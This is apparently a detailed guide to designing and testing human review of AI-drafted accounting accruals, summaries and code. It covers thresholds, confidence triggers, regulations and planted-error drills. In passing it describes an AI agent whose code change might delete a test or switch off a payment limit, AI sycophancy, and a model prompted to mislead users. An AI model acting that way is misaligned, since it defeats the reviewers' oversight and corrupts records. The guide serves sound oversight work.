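The company can calculate the review time from the steps. At ten minutes each, 400 accruals take a little over eight working days. If the accounts must close in three days, the company needs three reviewers, even before allowing time for missing suppliers and investigations. If the specification requires Owen's checks but one person has only three days to do them, the review will in practice be closer to Marta's.

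Authority means the reviewer can reject a draft, call a supplier and delay the batch without permission from whoever runs the AI system. COSO recommends separating the power to change an AI system's settings from the power to approve its output. Otherwise, someone who set the system up badly could approve the results.

### A weak and a strong specification

The two versions below cover the same 400 accruals.

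| | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Confirm that accruals are reasonable | Find wrong amounts, wrong months, costs not owed, missing suppliers and wrong methods |
| Items | The accruals list | Every draft in the locked batch, plus every supplier in the contract register and open purchase orders |
| Inputs | No instruction | Compare the files the AI system read with the contract register, including amendments |
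| Expectation | No instruction | Calculate the amount owed from the contract and the record of work before seeing the draft |
| When to investigate | "Unusual items" | Any difference over $50,000 |
| How to resolve a difference | Ask for an explanation | Get a document or a supplier's confirmation, then check whether the same cause affects other drafts |
| Record | Signature and date | Clause, both amounts, cause and evidence for each difference, and a count of outcomes that adds up to 400 |
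| Unfinished work | No instruction | The finance chief decides; the sign-off states the number |
| Reviewer | A finance manager | Someone who has passed the contract test, has ten minutes per draft and can hold the batch |

Marta could sign the weak version truthfully after missing 16 of the 20 errors. If she kept reviewing the way she does now under the strong version, she would have to skip steps or invent entries, and a tester could spot this by opening a few contracts. The strong version also addresses the gaps that inspectors found in auditors' work on real companies' reviews, such as not knowing what a reviewer compared or how the reviewer resolved a variance. It still doesn't establish a catch rate, because a person can follow every step and misread the contract.

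### Do checklists stop reviewers thinking?

Instructions this detailed may lead people to focus on finishing the list. Someone checking 400 accruals against nine instructions may tick boxes and miss a strange item that Marta, reading freely, would have noticed. The worry is reasonable, but there seems to be little direct evidence on whether detailed checklists make people better or worse at reviewing AI work.

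The closest argument concerns a different kind of checklist, used by auditors to judge whether a company's human oversight complies with the law. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, give sample items, such as whether the overseer has learned about the tendency to trust AI too much. They warn that an organization could satisfy such a list without its oversight being effective. The paper argues a position and reports no experiment, but a reviewer's checklist can have the same flaw. Marta could tick "Contract checked: yes" without opening the contract.

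Some evidence suggests that the right prompts can help people think. *First Impressions* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues found that combining AI explanations with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate at predicting diabetes. But guided reflection is different from a list of accounting checks, and because it was combined with explanations, the result doesn't show how much the reflection contributed. Vague instructions can also fail. Some of the programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues did only generic checks despite a general warning.

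The best response is to ask for findings instead of ticks. "Write the monthly fee and its clause number" takes a few seconds longer than "confirm the fee," but the reviewer can't easily complete it without opening the contract. The company can also drop steps that never affect a decision. *AI in audit* (2025), from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, similarly warns that excessive documentation can take time away from work that would improve an audit more.

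A final open question, such as "What could be wrong with this batch that these steps wouldn't show?", leaves room for reviewers to notice things the way Marta did. The company could test whether this works by planting a few errors that no step covers and comparing reviewers who have the checklist with reviewers who don't.

### Adapting the steps to summaries and code

The same approach works for other AI outputs, although the evidence differs:

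| | Figure | Summary with citations | Code change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write down first | The amount owed | The questions the summary must answer | The results the code should give, including in unusual cases |
| Source | Contract and record of work | The full source documents | The original request and a run of the code |
| Level of detail | Every accrual | Every claim a reader might act on | Every changed file, including tests and settings |
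| Likely omission | A supplier | An exception, or a newer document | A case in the request that the code doesn't handle |
| On a mismatch | Find the cause and correct the entry | Correct the claim and recheck others from that source | Reject the change and keep the failing case as a test |
| Record | Clause, both amounts, cause | The passage behind each claim | Version, inputs, expected and actual results |

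Suppose a summary of a 40-page consulting contract states that the company can end the contract with 30 days' notice, citing clause 14. The reviewer opens clause 14 and confirms this. But clause 22 imposes a $100,000 fee for ending the contract early, which the summary omits. Checking the citation can't reveal this fee. A reviewer who had first written "What does it cost to leave?" would notice that the summary has no answer and would check the contract.

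Checking citations is still worthwhile because it exposes invented sources and claims that the cited passage doesn't support. It also makes the choice of AI tool matter less. The FRC considers that auditors who check all of a research tool's output against the cited sources may need to document less about the tool.

Even then, the sources may be incomplete. In another of COSO's examples, a marketing team used AI to summarize competitors' product launches. One data feed stopped updating, but the system kept producing summaries, which left out a major competitor's new product. The team added a backup feed, human review and automatic checks on how recent the data were. The reviewer of a summary therefore needs a list of the sources it should cover and the date of the latest document from each.

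The wording of the question can also distort a summary. AICPA's *Accounting Research & AI* (2026) reports that research was by far the most common use of AI among accountants polled at an AICPA conference. It warns that accountants can rely on AI too much and that AI is prone to sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. An accountant who asks why an accrual can wait until April may get a persuasive case for waiting. The specification can require the reviewer to read the question as well as the answer, and to look for a passage in the rules that supports the opposite answer.

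For code, the reviewer should write down the expected results before running anything. Suppose an AI agent changes the accruals program so that it subtracts suppliers' credit notes. The reviewer writes that a $100,000 charge should become zero with a $100,000 credit note, become $70,000 with a $30,000 credit note, and stay the same with no credit note. Running these three cases would expose code that ignores credit notes or adds them. The reviewer shouldn't rely only on the agent's tests, because if the agent misunderstood the request, its tests may repeat the mistake.

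The reviewer also has to look at every file the agent changed, because a change that gets the calculation right can still delete a test or switch off a limit on payments.

### What current rules and guidance require

Neither the EU AI Act nor COSO's guidance sets a catch rate for human reviewers or a threshold above which they must investigate a discrepancy. Press accounts of the newest guidance for American auditors don't mention either.

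The AI Act's main provision on human review is Article 14, which applies to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. A tool that drafts a company's expense accruals probably wouldn't count as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias.

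The provision's most specific rule on checking concerns remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Even this rule sets only the number of reviewers, without addressing how often two people would catch a false match.

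These requirements don't apply yet. They take effect on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) identifies the amending law as Regulation 2026/1744 of July 8, 2026.

The delay leaves time to settle what "effectively" means. Langer and colleagues argue that without concrete, testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. In one test they describe, overseers would monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether the overseers detect bad outputs and correctly override them. This would produce something close to a catch rate. But such studies need expert staff, and their results may not apply to a different job or to the next version of the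 system. Langer and colleagues suggest using checklists first, then testing where the answers aren't clear enough.

COSO's guidance is much closer to the accruals problem. COSO published it on February 23, 2026, to extend its 2013 framework, the one companies use most to evaluate their financial controls, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*. It advises companies to treat AI outputs as "assertions requiring evidence rather than facts" and to match the amount of human checking to the risk. Deloitte thinks the guidance works best as an addition to the framework, not a rulebook.

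COSO distinguishes between relying on an AI system and merely using it. In its example, managers rely on the system if it matches ledger entries to documents and they approve the entries from its output alone. They don't rely on it if a person redoes the matching for all the items or a sample. By that test, Marta relies on the AI system and Owen doesn't. A company that relies on an AI system should record the instructions, settings and model version, how it chose any sample, and how it resolved exceptions.

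The treatment of samples seems too generous. If Owen redid 20 accruals and approved the other 380 from the AI system's list, the company would still depend on the system for 95% of the batch. Checking a sample can help estimate the error rate, but it doesn't correct errors in the drafts nobody opened.

COSO asks companies to set thresholds, including for the confidence an AI system must report before it posts an entry by itself, but leaves the values to them. It suggests measuring recall, which is a catch rate, for AI systems that search for anomalies, but gives no target. For human reviewers, it recommends periodic evaluations of how well they perform their checks, again without a number.

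The override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers change, is easy to collect. Deloitte lists it among the indicators to monitor, and the law firm DLA Piper advises companies to record and analyze overrides. The rate helps companies notice changes, but it's an ambiguous measure of the review. Marta overrides 1% of drafts and Owen 4.5%, and someone who saw only Marta's figure might conclude that the AI system was excellent.

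The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, issued its practice aid for auditors in October 2026. According to *AICPA issues AI guidance for financial statement auditors* (Umesh, 2026), one section covers companies' use of AI in financial reporting and the other covers auditors' use of it. In the second section, the AICPA advises the partner in charge of an audit to understand the AI tools the team uses, confirm that the firm has approved them and make sure staff use them properly.

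*AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the aid advises auditors to find out early how far a company relies on AI, whether directly in its accounting or indirectly through other parts of the business. Auditors remain responsible for supervision, review and their conclusions, whatever tools they use. The AICPA plans to add more detailed guidance on evaluating audit evidence when a company uses AI, which would be a natural place to explain how an auditor should test a review like Owen's.

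## Setting the threshold at which the reviewer investigates

Under the strong specification, Owen has to investigate any difference over $50,000, a threshold he has never had to justify. It works for him because the contracts are nearly exact, but many accruals aren't based on anything as precise.

Suppose a third manager, Ruth, reviews the batch one month using past invoices and project managers' estimates of the work done. Her expectation for each accrual is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so it usually differs from the AI system's figure even when that figure is right. She has to decide which differences are large enough to investigate.

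Signal detection theory describes decisions like whether to investigate a draft. The signal is an error, and the noise is the ordinary gap between a sound draft and the reviewer's expectation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats people's monitoring of AI systems as signal detection.

### Missed errors against false alarms

We assume that the gaps for sound drafts follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, around zero, with a standard deviation of $40,000. About two-thirds of the gaps are therefore within $40,000 of zero. A $100,000 error shifts the curve by $100,000 without changing its width. Ruth investigates whenever the gap exceeds her threshold in either direction.

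If she sets the threshold at $100,000, the size of the error that matters, she catches only half of the errors of that size. The gaps for wrong drafts average $100,000, so half of them fall below the threshold. She also investigates about 5 of the 380 sound drafts, because the threshold is 2.5 standard deviations and 1.2% of the gaps for sound drafts are larger than that.

If she lowers the threshold to $50,000, she misses an error only when her expectation is off by more than $50,000 in the direction that hides it. That happens 11% of the time, so she catches 89% of the errors, or about 18 of the 20. But 21% of the sound drafts now also exceed the threshold, causing about 80 false alarms.

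The last two columns of the table show what happens if Ruth gets hold of timesheets and halves the standard deviation to $20,000:

| Threshold | Errors caught ($40,000 spread) | False alarms ($40,000 spread) | Errors caught ($20,000 spread) | False alarms ($20,000 spread) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 50% | 5 | 50% | 0 |
| $75,000 | 73% | 23 | 89% | 0 |
| $50,000 | 89% | 80 | 99% | 5 |
| $25,000 | 97% | 202 | almost 100% | 80 |

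Lowering the threshold reduces missed errors but adds false alarms. With the timesheets and a $50,000 threshold, Ruth has fewer of both. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines a detector's sensitivity as the distance between the centers of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The timesheets raise Ruth's sensitivity from 2.5 to 5, whereas changing the threshold cannot raise it.

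The top row is an exception, because the catch rate stays at 50% however good the expectation is. A threshold equal to the error that matters always gives an even chance of missing it. A reviewer who wants to catch errors nine times in ten needs a margin:

smallest error caught nine times in ten = threshold + 1.28 × standard deviation

For Ruth's $50,000 threshold, that is about $101,000 without the timesheets and $76,000 with them. If the company needs her to catch 80% of $100,000 errors without the timesheets, she can set the threshold no higher than about $66,000 and must accept 37 false alarms.

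The same arithmetic applies to a rule that the PCAOB proposed in June 2024 for auditors who test an account by comparing it with the amount they expected. According to the PCAOB's *Statement In Support of Substantive Analytical Procedures*, auditors would have to set the threshold at or below tolerable misstatement, which is roughly the most error they can accept in an account. In CAQ's *Comment Letter* (2024), the profession asked the board to remove this maximum. But the maximum is already loose, since an auditor who set the threshold there would miss about half of the errors equal to tolerable misstatement.

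Erica Williams, then the PCAOB's chair, said the board had seen auditors fail to determine what difference would need investigation, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Looks to Clarify Auditing Rules on Substantive Analytical Procedures*.

### Choosing by cost

A company that judged Ruth by the share of drafts she classified correctly would choose a bad threshold. She classifies about 96% of drafts correctly at a threshold of $100,000, but only 79% at $50,000, because the lower threshold leads her to raise false alarms about many sound drafts. But the higher threshold leaves ten errors in the ledger instead of two.

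*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out the standard way to choose a threshold from the error rate, the sensitivity and the costs. The reviewer should investigate when

likelihood ratio > (sound drafts ÷ wrong drafts) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ saving from a catch)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a gap of that size is for a wrong draft than for a sound one. Suppose an investigation takes 30 minutes and a missed error takes up 10 hours later. Each catch then saves 560 minutes, which is the 10 hours minus the investigation and a 10-minute repair. The right-hand side is (380 ÷ 20) × (30 ÷ 560), or about 1.

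If overstatements and understatements are equally common, Ruth reaches that ratio at a gap of about $61,000. With that threshold she catches 83% of the errors and raises about 47 false alarms. If a missed error used up 100 hours, the best threshold would fall to about $23,000, and she would raise more than 200 false alarms.

If a better AI system cut the error rate to 1%, the best threshold would rise to about $88,000 and Ruth would catch only 62% of the errors. Here again, a better AI system saves time before it reduces escaped errors. A company that also requires a minimum catch rate should use either the best threshold or the threshold that achieves that rate, whichever is lower.

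### Measuring how good the expectation is

These calculations depend on the standard deviation, which reviewers may judge poorly. *Auditors' Assessment and Incorporation of Expectation Precision in Evidential Analytical Procedures* (McDaniel and Simmons, 2007) tested whether auditors could judge how precise an expectation was. Overall, the auditors' judgments reflected both how predictable the account was and how detailed the information was. But when the account was hard to predict, their judgments didn't reflect the level of detail.

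Ruth can measure the spread by comparing her past expectations with the invoices that arrived later. Thirty comparisons would give only a rough estimate. If that estimate were $40,000, the true spread could plausibly be anywhere from $32,000 to $54,000. At $54,000, a $50,000 threshold would catch 83% of the errors and raise about 135 false alarms.

She should also check whether the gaps roughly follow a bell curve. Owen's don't, because he is usually exactly right and occasionally far off. Lowering his threshold from $50,000 to $40,000 would therefore change very little.

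### Totals, small errors and percentages

Comparing totals hides errors that cancel, and it also makes a single error harder to detect. Suppose Ruth compares the accruals in groups of 20. If her mistakes on individual accruals are independent, the standard deviation of her estimate of a group total is $40,000 × √20, or about $179,000. With a $50,000 threshold, she would investigate 78% of the correct totals. Raising the threshold to $224,000 would reduce that share to 21%, but she would then catch a lone $100,000 error only 28% of the time, compared with 89% when she checks each accrual.

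The PCAOB's *AS 2305*, the existing standard for these comparisons, therefore favors monthly figures over annual ones and figures for each location over company-wide totals. It also notes that totals can reveal things that individual records don't. For example, comparing total salaries with the number of employees may reveal unauthorized payments.

Totals also help catch small errors that are all in the same direction, such as the outdated prices that made all 400 accruals $5,000 too low. Ruth can add all 400 gaps, keeping the plus and minus signs. The sum has a standard deviation of $40,000 × √400, or $800,000, and the faulty prices shift it by $2 million. If she investigated any net gap above $1 million in either direction, she would notice the fault 89% of the time and investigate needlessly in 21% of sound months.

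Ruth therefore needs one threshold for each draft and another for the batch, and has to record the gaps she doesn't investigate. Similarly, AS 2305 requires auditors to consider whether small misstatements could add up to an unacceptable amount. The sum of Ruth's gaps is useful only if her expectations are not biased in one direction. If she relied on invoices at last year's prices, the sum would be close to zero.

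A percentage threshold lets larger errors go uninvestigated as the balance grows. John Fogarty, then a Deloitte partner, gave "the greater of $X or Y%" as an example of an imprecise limit in the finance magazine CFO. If Ruth investigates differences above the greater of $50,000 or 10%, she will ignore a $100,000 error in a $3 million accrual because her threshold is $300,000. The error does the same harm whatever the size of the accrual. Her expectation may well be less exact for large accruals, but that is a reason to get better evidence about them.

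Fogarty also criticized reviews that consider only items with variances. Suppose a supplier raises its monthly fee from $100,000 to $200,000, but the AI system and the budget both still use the old fee. The accrual matches the budget but is $100,000 too low. A reviewer can't find this error by lowering the threshold, because there is no variance.

### Expectations that borrow from the draft

The same PCAOB proposal would prohibit auditors from basing an expectation on the company's own figure, which it calls "circular auditing". A reviewer of AI drafts can easily do this by accident. If the AI system misreads a contract and Ruth takes her expected amount from its summary, both her amount and the draft's will contain the $100,000 error, so the difference between them won't show it.

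Partial borrowing also weakens the review. If Ruth moved her expectation halfway toward each draft before comparing the two, like the pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions*, every gap would shrink by half. Her $50,000 threshold would work like a $100,000 one, and her catch rate would fall from 89% to 50%. She would also raise fewer false alarms, so the review might seem to have improved.

The company can judge whether an expectation is independent enough by asking the questions that AS 2305 gives auditors about their data. These include whether the data came from outside the company and, if not, whether the people who supplied them are independent of whoever is responsible for the amount. For an AI draft, the company should also ask whether the AI system produced or altered the data.

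### When the output has no number

A contract summary or a medical note has no dollar gap, but the reviewer still has to decide how much doubt justifies an investigation. The specification can set this by the harm an error could do. For a contract summary, the rules might be:

| Possible harm | When to investigate |
|---|---|
| Severe, such as a missed termination fee | Any doubt about the claim, or any question left unanswered |
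| Moderate, such as a wrong contact for disputes | The reviewer can't find a passage that supports the claim |
| Mild, such as a misspelled name | Three or more in the same document |

The last rule is the equivalent of Ruth's batch threshold, since several careless mistakes may mean that the AI system read the document badly.

If the instructions leave this point vague, two reviewers can report very different error rates for the same work. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) showed how large the difference can be in a study of three commercial AI scribes, which draft medical notes from consultations. The scribes wrote 565 notes on 142 recorded or scripted consultations. One scribe described a physical examination that couldn't have taken place, because the consultation was by telephone.

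The reviewers were also AI models. Claude Opus 5 searched the notes for possible errors, and 5,898 were important enough to go to a panel of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5. Both were told to reject any suspected error they could defensibly reject, and a third model settled disagreements. The panel upheld 618 errors, and 31% of the notes contained at least one.

The researchers then took 115 of the notes and changed only the instruction, telling Claude Opus 5 to uphold anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. The share of notes in which it upheld at least one error rose from 28% to 97%. The choice of reviewer also affected the result, as GPT-5.5 flagged 55% of the notes under the original instruction.

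Neither 28% nor 97% is the true error rate. Two clinicians looked at 13 suspected errors that the panel had rated important but rejected, and judged all 13 genuine, which suggests the original standard was too demanding. But the clinicians judged 45 of the 46 items they saw to be genuine, including errors the panel had upheld, so they may have tended to accept any flagged item.

The standard also affects which kinds of error a review appears to find. The panel upheld 32% of suspected errors in doses and measurements, which a reviewer can check against the transcript, but 6% of suspected omissions, where the reviewer has to judge what belongs in the note. When the instruction changed, the share of reports of text under the wrong heading that were upheld rose from 4% to 88% in the smaller sample.

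A clinic that tolerated errors in 5% of signed notes would need its doctors to catch 82% of the faulty notes if it used the 28% figure, and 95% if it used the 97% figure. The clinic has to decide first what counts as an error, then measure both the error rate and the catch rate by that standard.

A reviewer's standard can also shift without anyone changing the instructions. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that the design of an AI system can change how much evidence people require while their overall accuracy stays the same. A company that tracks only accuracy wouldn't notice if its reviewers began to miss more errors and raise fewer false alarms.

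### AI confidence as a trigger

Some companies may want to use the AI system's own confidence score to decide which outputs a person checks. Such a score can be good in two ways. It is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers with a score of 80% are right. It discriminates if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones.

Above all, a trigger needs discrimination, which is the ability to separate wrong drafts from right ones. If the AI system reported 95% confidence in every accrual, its scores would be perfectly calibrated, because 95% of the drafts are right, but Ruth couldn't use them to tell which 20 are wrong.

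Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, found something similar in a small model that mostly answered questions about short passages. When the model scored its own answers, it used only eight different scores for 10,705 answers. Its average score was fairly close to its accuracy, but no threshold could select a group of answers of which 90% were right.

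The researchers did much better with a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. They could pass 62% of the answers without review, and 95% of those were correct. On six sets of questions that they hadn't trained the classifier on, they could pass only 21% at the same accuracy, even with the best threshold for those questions.

Larger models vary a great deal in calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and scored them by the average squared difference between their confidence and the result. Five scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence in each answer. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the best, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was by far the worst, although it was one of the newest Google models tested.

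Good calibration on one task may not carry over to another. When GPT-5.6 Sol tried to identify AI-generated portraits, its average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy, according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). But on the question-answering tests in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), the same model reported about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) found that four models were underconfident when recommending films and overconfident when recommending toys.

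Newer models still differ in how reliable their stated confidence is. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), models tried to name the author of a text. Claude Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in only 0.3% of its answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported 43% confidence on average but was right 5% of the time.

Some models give higher confidence scores to their wrong answers than to their right ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found this in Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o on a test of judging authors' ages. Claude Fable 5 gave slightly higher scores to its right answers.

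Confidence thresholds have worked in some cases. *Sem-Detect* (2026), a tool for detecting AI-written peer reviews, could classify 79% of the reviews automatically with 94.7% accuracy if it sent the rest to a person. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested a model on 18 labeling tasks and found worse results. Labels with at least 90% confidence were 81.5% accurate on the median task, below the 85% the researchers had hoped for. On a task about empathy, 78% of the labels had that much confidence, but only 38% of those were right.

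Even a good reviewer can miss most errors if a confidence trigger sends him only low-confidence drafts. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, 72% of the wrong answers had confidence of at least 80%. If the accruals followed the same pattern and Owen saw only drafts below 80%, he would see 28% of the errors. He catches 90% of the errors he reviews, so the overall catch rate would be 0.28 × 0.9, or about 25%, not much better than Marta's.

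A company can more safely use a low score to prompt extra checks on top of the normal review. Scores can also help it estimate its error rate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) recommends sampling from every confidence band and weighting each band's results by its size.

Suppose 300 accruals have high scores and 100 have low ones. Someone checks 20 from each group and finds one error in the high-scoring group and four in the low-scoring group. The estimated overall error rate is 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 20%, or 8.75%. This works even if the scores are badly calibrated, because the company uses them only to sort the accruals into groups.

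The score also depends on how the company asks for it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that six openly available models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when a user supplied it. Presenting the draft as the user's work made the scores better calibrated, but better calibration alone wouldn't ensure that the scores separate right drafts from wrong ones.

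When a score does discriminate, a company can set two thresholds, accepting cases above the upper one, rejecting those below the lower one and sending the rest to people. Muric and Minton (2026) use this method in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*. They found that moving the thresholds further apart to send people more cases eventually brings little improvement for the added work.

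### Recording and revising the threshold

The company should set the threshold before the reviewer sees the month's drafts. Otherwise, someone could choose $110,000 to avoid investigating a difference of $105,000. The company should also record the error the threshold has to catch, the standard deviation and the data used to estimate it, the expected catch rate and number of false alarms, and who approved the threshold.

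The company can use these forecasts to notice when the threshold needs revising. With a $50,000 threshold, Ruth expects about 98 flags a month, of which 80 are false alarms. If she gets 200 flags, either her expectations or the AI system's drafts have become worse. The company should also recalculate the threshold after a change to the model, the source data or the size of error that matters.

Limited staffing can lead an organization to choose a threshold that produces only as many flags as its staff can handle. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, found in its *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) that U.S. Bank had capped the number of alerts generated by its software for detecting suspicious transactions. An employee's notes described the number of alerts the staff worked on as increasingly "based solely on staffing levels". As late as 2012, the bank had 30 investigators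 and more than $340 billion in assets.

The bank's own staff had found the problem by investigating a sample of transactions just below the alert limits. In November 2011, they concluded that about half of the transactions they had examined over the previous year had led to a report of suspicious activity. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank instead stopped the testing in April 2012. A later review, which mostly covered six-month periods in 2013 and 2014, found that the bank had failed to report more than $318 million in suspicious activity because of the suppressed alerts.

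A tester can run the same check on Ruth's threshold. By her figures, about 93 drafts a month should have gaps between $30,000 and $50,000, and only one or two of those should be wrong. If the tester investigates 20 of them and finds 10 errors, the threshold is far too high.

The number of flags is another clue. If Ruth's threshold is fixed, her monthly count should vary by chance, mostly between 82 and 114. If she reports exactly 60 every month, she is probably stopping at 60. A threshold that rises whenever someone leaves the team should also raise suspicion.

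Limited staff time is a legitimate reason to accept a higher threshold if the company records what it gives up. If Ruth has time for only 15 investigations a month, she would need a threshold of about $100,000. Whoever approves that threshold should know that she will miss half of the errors that matter.

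## Testing whether the review would catch an error

Suppose Owen now works to the strong specification, and the company requires him to catch at least 80% of the $100,000 errors. His count of corrections can't show whether he does, because nobody knows how many errors the batch contained.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep the appearance of human control while weakening the reality. It recommends explicit tests of whether reviewers can exercise independent judgment. The company could run five kinds of test:

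| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the reviewer | What the reviewer intends to do | Whether they do it, and what they miss |
| Inspect the record | Whether they carried out the steps | Errors they missed while doing so |
| Repeat the review | Whether a second person reaches the same answers | Errors that both people miss |
| Blind second review of released outputs | Roughly how many errors escaped | Errors that the second reviewer also misses |
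| Planted errors | The share of those errors that the reviewer catches | Errors of other kinds |

### What the first four tests can prove

Asking reviewers how they check the output is a quick way to find a badly designed review. If Marta says she looks for amounts that seem odd, the tester knows she will miss errors that look plausible. But a good answer proves little, because reviewers aren't aware of the errors they miss. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave people a new display for checking the work of AI agents. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but the display had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

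The record is better evidence because the tester can compare it with the contracts, but a record of what a reviewer flagged still doesn't give the catch rate. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), people examined 316 flags from an AI system that looks for mistakes in published research papers, and confirmed 263 of them, or 83%. But when the researchers inserted 90 mistakes of their own, the system found only 60% of them.

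Repeating the review is a weak test because errors are rare. If the tester redoes 40 accruals and 5% are wrong, the sample will contain two errors on average, and 13% of the time it will contain none. Agreement on the other 38 mostly confirms that those accruals were correct, which is little evidence that the review would catch an error.

In a blind second review, someone rechecks a random sample of finished accruals without knowing which ones the first reviewer questioned. Suppose Marta corrects 4 accruals in a batch of 400, and the second reviewer then finds 4 errors in a sample of 100 from the finished batch. That suggests 16 errors remain in the whole batch, so Marta caught about 4 of 20. Because the sample is small, she could plausibly have missed anywhere from 4 to 40 errors. Even if she missed only 4, she caught only about half.

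Both reviewers also need the same definition of an error, as the audit of AI medical scribes by Fox and colleagues showed.

### Choosing which errors to plant

In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) compare planting errors to the fake scam emails that many companies send their staff. They advise choosing mistakes that aren't too obvious but are serious enough to matter.

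Planting obvious errors makes a review look better than it is. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), researchers put errors into scientific papers, and almost every AI reviewer they tested caught more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones. In *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical physics calculations, five AI models caught at least 96.7% of the planted errors. But most of those errors were large, and half of the calculations contained an error, whereas few errors reach a real clinical check.

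The best planted errors are modeled on the company's own past errors. Wrong amounts might include a monthly fee of $150,000 misread as $50,000, a price that predates an amendment, or hours taken from the wrong timesheet. To plant an omission, the tester removes the draft for a supplier on the contract register. The tester shouldn't copy only the errors Owen has caught, because that would tilt the test toward errors he is good at catching. The tester can find errors he missed by checking later invoices and blind second reviews.

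Hunter and colleagues suggest that an AI system could also write the mistakes. They told GPT-4o mini to mislead the user as convincingly as possible, and it attributed a heart sound to the wrong condition. Generating errors this way is faster than altering drafts by hand, but an error written to persuade may not resemble one the system makes by accident.

### Running the test

For the accruals, the procedure could be:

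1. The tester picks drafts at random and confirms from the contracts that they are correct.
2. The tester saves the correct version of each draft and changes one thing in a copy.
3. The altered drafts go into the batch before anyone locks it. The tester also changes any summary or log that would give them away.
4. Owen reviews the batch as usual.
5. For each planted error, the tester records whether Owen flagged it, whether he found the cause and whether he corrected the amount.
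6. The tester restores the correct drafts, and Owen reviews them. Before the batch enters the ledger, a second person confirms that the tester has restored every planted draft.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) recommends similar first steps for testing AI judgment in science: establishing the answer independently, keeping a verified reference and introducing one known change. A tester who hasn't established the answer might try to plant an error by adding $100,000 to an accrual that was already $100,000 too low, and correct it instead.

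Reviewers can know that the company runs such tests, as long as they don't know when. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center sent its own analysts 317 samples disguised as real cases between 2015 and 2018. The center disguised them because analysts know when they are taking an announced test. The analysts correctly reported no alcohol in all 89 samples that contained none.

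The accruals test should count false alarms too, since a reviewer who questioned every draft would get a perfect score on the planted errors. The separate entries for flagging and correcting matter because reviewers don't always correct the errors they notice.

Removing the planted errors is the most dangerous step, because if the tester forgets to remove one, the company has put a $100,000 error into its own accounts. Hunter and colleagues describe a drill for doctors who send AI-drafted emails to patients, in which the software blocks every email until the drill is over and doctors can suspend the drill in an emergency. They would run drills for nuclear command only in a training environment, because even a brief false reading on a live system is too dangerous. A company with a tight month-end deadline could similarly test Owen on a copy of an old batch, although he might guess that it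 was a test.

### How many errors to plant

If each planted error is a separate chance to miss one, then:

chance of catching them all = (catch rate)^(number planted)

A reviewer who catches 80% of errors has a 4.4% chance of catching 14 out of 14, and a worse reviewer has a smaller chance. A perfect score on 14 therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the catch rate is at least 80%. If the company wants to allow some misses, it has to plant more:

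| Errors planted | Misses allowed | Chance of passing at an 80% catch rate | At 90% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 4.4% | 23% | 49% |
| 22 | 1 | 4.8% | 34% | 70% |
| 30 | 2 | 4.4% | 41% | 81% |
| 82 | 10 | 4.6% | 81% | over 99% |

Many good reviewers fail small tests. Owen catches 90% of errors, but he would fail the 14-error test 77% of the time. To give him about an 80% chance of passing, the company would have to plant 82 errors, which would take just over eight months at ten a month.

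One miss in 14 is therefore weak evidence against a reviewer. Six or more misses would show, with similar confidence, that the catch rate is below 80%, but one to five would not settle whether it is above or below that level.

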